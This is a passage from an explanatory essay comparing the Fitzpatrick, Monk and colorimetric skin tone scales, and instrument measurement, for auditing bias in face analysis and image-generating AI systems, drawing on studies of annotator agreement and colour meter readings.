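Adding steps from light to dark still leaves out a way in which skin varies. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, point out that skin also ranges from red to yellow, and that two people with equally light skin can differ in this respect. They measure it with the hue angle, calculated from the two colour coordinates that accompany lightness:

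h* = arctan(b* / a*)

For skin, the hue angle lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow). Thong and colleagues separate "red" from "yellow" skin at 55° and light from dark skin at a lightness (L*) of 60.

They tried this on the software Twitter used to crop pictures, which had to choose between two faces 22,500 times. The 739 faces came from collections photographed under controlled conditions. On average, the software had about a 61% chance of choosing a light face over a dark one, and about a 58% chance of choosing a red face over a yellow one. Hue made a difference among light faces and among dark faces, so lightness alone could not explain its effect. An audit that recorded only whether faces were light or dark would have missed the effect of hue.

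Thong and colleagues also used an image generator to make the skin in 30,000 portraits redder while keeping its lightness the same. Microsoft's smile detector was right about 81% of the unsmiling faces before the change and 70% after it. The generator may also have changed other features, but comparing the redder portraits with regenerated versions of the same portraits removes some of that error. The face recognition results are less convincing, because most of the differences by hue were about one percentage point on a test of only 1,000 pairs of pictures.

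*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two image generators, gives a further reason to distrust the Fitzpatrick scale, which is that it does not record hue. The Monk scale has the same problem, because its ten tones also form a single row from light to dark. Recording hue too, even only as "red" or "yellow", would double the number of groups and again leave fewer images in each.

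### What this means for *Gender Shades*

Buolamwini and Gebru found a large gap between their two pooled groups. That gap does not depend on fine categories, so Monk's second argument does not undermine it. If the errors were concentrated among people with the darkest skin, the pooled figures understate how badly the systems served them.

According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, two of the three systems misclassified 46.5% and 46.8% of the women labelled type VI, close to the error rate of about 50% expected from guessing. The pooled error rates for darker-skinned women were all below 35%, so pooling hid these higher rates, much as in the invented audit.

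Here the six types did help to locate the errors, and the quickest improvement would have been to give type VI its own row in the main results. The error rate in that row would have been less certain, because type VI women were only some of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women. If there were 100 of them, the rate would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. Type VI is also the last step on the scale, so nobody can tell from the labels whether the systems did equally badly on all of these women or far worse on those with the darkest skin.

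## Whether the Monk scale is a better tool

Even if the Fitzpatrick scale is unfit for fairness audits, the Monk scale is not necessarily the right replacement, because an auditor could switch to a colour meter or another chart. The case for the Monk scale needs its own evidence, above all that annotators can apply it consistently and that the tones they choose match the skin.

### How Monk chose the ten tones

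Monk's wife urged him to develop a comprehensive scale after she became pregnant in 2019 and the couple wondered what skin tone their child might have, according to the Harvard Gazette. Monk told the FDA that he based the colours on extensive fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software that creates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of ultraviolet exposure and skin tone. The National Social Life, Health, and Aging Project, a survey of older Americans, adopted the scale in 2021, a year before Google released it.

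Monk stopped at ten tones because more would start to cause problems for annotators, and later evidence supports this. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025), Weir, Li and colleagues had two raters judge the skin of patients at a New York cancer centre with the Monk scale and with Pantone's SkinTone Guide, which has 138 swatches. The raters' agreement was 0.75 with the Monk scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With the Pantone guide, it was 0.45 for how dark the skin was and 0.37 for its undertone.

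It is less clear why Monk chose these ten colours. Weir and colleagues found no public account of how he selected or spaced them, and Cook and colleagues say much the same. In his slides, Monk lists his sources but doesn't explain how he got from them to the final colours.

The slides do give each tone's hex code, the notation that web designers use for screen colours. Converting the codes to lightness gives these values:

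| Monk tone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* | 94 | 92 | 93 | 87 | 78 | 55 | 43 | 31 | 21 | 15 |

The Monk scale's tones are very unevenly spaced in lightness (L*). Tones 1 to 3 are almost equally light, and tone 3 is slightly lighter than tone 2. Between tones 5 and 6, L* drops by 23 points, and a lot of real skin falls in that gap. The women of phototype III in the study by Sommers and colleagues, for example, had an average L* of about 60. Someone with an L* of 65 has to choose between a swatch that is 13 points too light and one that is 10 points too dark. Cook and colleagues' volunteers had L* values between about 30 and 70, a range that contains only tones 6, 7 and 8.

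One reply is that the swatches are reference points for human judgement and don't need to match anyone's skin exactly. Annotators usually see each tone as a shaded ball containing several shades, and they have to allow for the lighting in the photograph anyway. Tones 1 to 3 also differ in hue, since their yellowness (b*) rises from 6 to 8 to 14. If annotators reliably choose tone 4 for the same sort of face, the label is useful even if the face is darker than the swatch. (The reply works less well for the printed version. Monk's instructions for that are to punch holes in the card, hold it over the skin and find the closest match.)

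The reply does not justify treating the tone numbers as measurements. An audit that reported "one more error in a hundred for each darker tone" would count the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, which is about ten times as large in lightness. The reply also doesn't help software that compares pixels directly with the hex codes. *The Limits of Ordinal Skintone Measurement* compared the Monk colours with yearbook photographs of every high school senior in one American county and found that the colours were unevenly spaced and that many would almost never occur in real faces. Some of the mismatch may come from the cameras and lighting used for the photographs.

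### Can annotators apply it consistently?

The main evidence that they can comes from Schumann and colleagues, a team that included Monk. They assembled 1,515 images of 19 people who together covered all ten tones. Each person posed in varied lighting, and all their pictures were taken within four hours so that the skin itself would not change. Monk decided the final labels and chose the picture that best showed each person's skin tone, which the team paired with one in different lighting.

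The team tried dermatologists in a pilot, but they tended to judge the tone of the skin hidden under people's clothes. Five photographers in India and five in the United States then labelled the well-lit pictures and, about a week later, the harder ones. The Indian group's median label was within one tone of Monk's in 88.9% of cases and the American group's in 83.4%. Trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines then labelled the whole collection, with five people from each country judging each image. Their pooled median was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. The average distance from Monk's labels was 0.78 of a tone in both good and poor lighting.

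Skin tone labels varied with where annotators lived. Photographers in India tended to rate one of the 19 people between 3 and 5, while those in the United States tended to choose between 5 and 7. Crowd annotators' labels also varied by region, both for these images and for 86,809 faces in Open Images, a large public collection. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. This would average out regional differences, but not the racial bias that Cook and colleagues found, which persisted even with around 250 raters per image.

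These are good results for a ten-step scale, but the labels were checked against Monk's own. The results show that people can learn to label faces as Monk does, but not that Monk's labels match the skin, because the study did not compare them with instrument readings. Coming within one tone is also a lenient test, since one tone can mean a difference of 2 points of lightness or 23. Because nobody labelled the same pictures with the Fitzpatrick scale, the study can't show which scale is easier to apply.

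*Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025) compared the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. Three annotators used both to rate pictures of the foreheads and cheeks of 90 patients at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. Agreement between the annotators was 0.66 with a Fitzpatrick colour chart and 0.64 with the Monk scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. The margins of error were very wide, but a second measure of agreement was 0.41 for both scales.

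Agreement was higher in Schumann and colleagues' study, at 0.86 to 0.94 within each region. Their annotators were trained and saw the whole image. The people they judged were also spread evenly from very light to very dark skin, which raises this kind of statistic because large differences are easy to agree on.

Monk told the FDA that his scale is as easy to use as the Fitzpatrick scale. Cu and colleagues' result fits that claim, since their annotators agreed with each other about equally well on both scales, even though Monk's has four more categories. But the result gives no reason to expect that switching to Monk's scale would make labels more reliable.

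The annotation procedure also matters. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found that the choice between the two scales had no significant effect on agreement among 165 annotators, but that they agreed more when shown a face instead of a patch of skin. The annotators were also generally more certain of their answers when the scale ran from dark to light. Cook and colleagues' volunteers rated their own skin 0.7 of a Monk tone lighter when the swatches were on a white background instead of a grey one.

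### The two scales against instruments

The study of 789 adults by Lipnick and colleagues provides the clearest evidence of what the extra tones add. The researchers rated the colour of each person's forehead by eye on both scales, using a Fitzpatrick colour chart from the internet, and also measured it with an instrument. The table gives the median typology angle of the people in each category. Lower angles mean darker skin.

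| Fitzpatrick type | Median angle | Closest Monk tones | Median angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 41° | 1, 2, 3 | 50°, 43°, 41° |
| II | 35° | 4 | 33° |
| III | 25° | 5 | 25° |
| IV | 11° | 6 | 13° |
| V | −12° | 7 | −13° |
| VI | −44° | 8, 9, 10 | −44°, −58°, −73° |

Monk tones 4 to 8 correspond almost exactly to Fitzpatrick types II to VI. The extra tones are at the ends of the scale, so the Monk scale has a wider range but is hardly any finer in the middle. It splits type VI into three, a distinction that *Gender Shades* lacked. It is little better for people with medium to dark brown skin, because neither scale has a tone between about −13° and −44°.

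The darkest tones may also be hard to use in practice, because few people in these studies had them. Only two people had tone 10, and the figures for it are what one would expect from such a small group.

The Monk scale was better at identifying dark skin. Of the people in tones 8 to 10, 77% had an angle below −30°, the usual cutoff for dark skin, compared with 51% of those in Fitzpatrick types V and VI. But angles varied widely within tones. In tone 4, they ranged from 53°, which is light skin, to −32°, just past the cutoff for dark.

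Diamantidis and colleagues also found that Monk tones followed measured pigmentation more closely than Fitzpatrick types did among their 517 Dutch patients. The advantage was greatest when patients rated themselves. Agreement between patients' ratings and a trained investigator's was 0.91 on the Monk scale and 0.76 on the Fitzpatrick scale, although this statistic tends to be higher for scales with more steps. Monk self-ratings are therefore useful to an auditor who can ask the people pictured to rate their own skin.

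Weir and colleagues' comparison also favours the Monk scale, but it did not treat the two scales equally. They plotted colour meter readings from 501 patches of skin and checked how tightly the patches in each category clustered. On an index where lower is better, the Monk scale scored 2.7 and the Fitzpatrick scale 10.6. However, raters chose a Monk tone for each patch, whereas each patient had a single phototype, based on questions about sunburn, that applied from the forehead to the sole of the foot and so couldn't reflect differences between parts of the body. Both scales scored close to zero on a second index, which indicates weak clustering.

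The same study came closest to testing whether changing the scale reveals unfairness that would otherwise go unnoticed, the question that matters most to an auditor. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on 587 pictures of harmless skin lesions and compared its risk scores across skin tones. Only type VI stood out on the Fitzpatrick scale, while tones 8 and 9 stood out on the Monk scale, where the scores also diverged more sharply as the tones grew further apart. Weir and colleagues suggest that the Monk scale may therefore be better at identifying groups at risk of misdiagnosis.

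The evidence for this is thin, because only 27 pictures had Monk tone 8 and 11 had tone 9, while 99 had Fitzpatrick type VI. The researchers compared groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which tends to be bigger in small groups even when there is no real difference between them. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.29 between the 11 pictures of tone 9 and the 53 of tone 1, but only about 0.13 between types VI and I. Some of the sharper divergence on the Monk scale may therefore come from the small size of its darkest groups.

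### The case for colour meters

An instrument is the obvious choice for recording skin colour. Weir and colleagues took three readings at each site, which needed only a few seconds, and the readings agreed almost perfectly (0.98). Diamantidis and colleagues recommend using instruments rather than either scale where feasible. Lipnick and colleagues, who include Monk, conclude that researchers should not rely on visual scales alone to ensure that a study includes a diverse range of skin colours.

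Auditors who measure skin tone with instruments still have to divide the readings into bands to report error rates by group. The standard bands for the typology angle came from studies of mostly light-skinned people, and they put everyone below −30° in a single group. Monk's complaint about the Fitzpatrick scale also applies to these bands, and Lipnick and colleagues propose splitting the darkest group at −50°.

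Cook and colleagues offer a compromise, a colour chart derived from instrument readings. Their Colorimetric Skin Tone scale has ten swatches, spaced evenly in lightness from 20 to 70. They set the other colour coordinates from 2,517 measurements of faces, so that each swatch has the typical colour of skin at its lightness.

They then asked volunteers to find their own skin on the colorimetric scale and on Monk's, and compared each swatch with the average measured colour of the people who chose it. On a white background, eight of the ten colorimetric swatches were reasonably close (within 15 units of colour distance), but only three of Monk's were. Monk's swatches matched worst at the light end. On a grey background, all groups preferred the colorimetric scale, and Black volunteers preferred it most strongly, even though the Monk scale is meant to include people with darker skin. On white,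 the Asian, Hispanic and White volunteers preferred Monk's.

The designers of the colorimetric scale ran this test themselves, using the same kind of measurements they had used to choose the scale's colours, so a close match was to be expected. A better test is how well people's answers follow their measured skin colour. Skin colour, race and viewing conditions together accounted for 61% of the variation in answers on the colorimetric scale and 57% on Monk's. Both figures are about twice that for self-reported phototype, so using either colour chart matters much more than which one is chosen.

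Cu and colleagues point out that instruments such as colour meters are not feasible for existing photographs, which many auditors have to work with. Colour meters also can't be used on people in AI-generated images, who have no physical skin to measure. Estimating skin colour from an image with software is a poor substitute when the lighting varies. Weir and colleagues calculated the typology angle from close-up skin images and found almost no agreement with the colour meter (0.00 to 0.19).

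Human judgement also suits some audits better, such as checking whether an image search shows people of all skin tones, because the result depends on how viewers perceive the people in the images. Physical colour matters more when testing whether a sensor works on dark skin. Monk told the FDA that both kinds of measurement are important because they may capture different causes of error.

The FDA's non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends using both the Monk scale and the typology angle. It sorts Monk tones into the groups 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Diamantidis and colleagues found that 67% of the middle group overlapped with the lightest group in measured pigmentation, and 63% with the darkest. This overlap is a good reason to keep the instrument reading.

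### Who uses the Monk scale

Google released the scale openly in 2022 so others could use it in their products. The company also used the scale to evaluate photo filters designed to work across skin tones, and let people searching for make-up ideas narrow the results by skin tone. Meta adopted the scale in 2023 for its FACET benchmark and the second version of Casual Conversations.

Schumann and colleagues also name DALL-Eval, a test of image generators, as an early use of the Monk scale. It matched the pixels of a face directly to a colour scale, which they consider unreliable when lighting varies. The uneven spacing of the swatches also matters most for this method.

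Monk told the Harvard Gazette that he hopes companies will check that their products work equally well for all skin tones, "whether that's using the Monk Skin Tone Scale or not".
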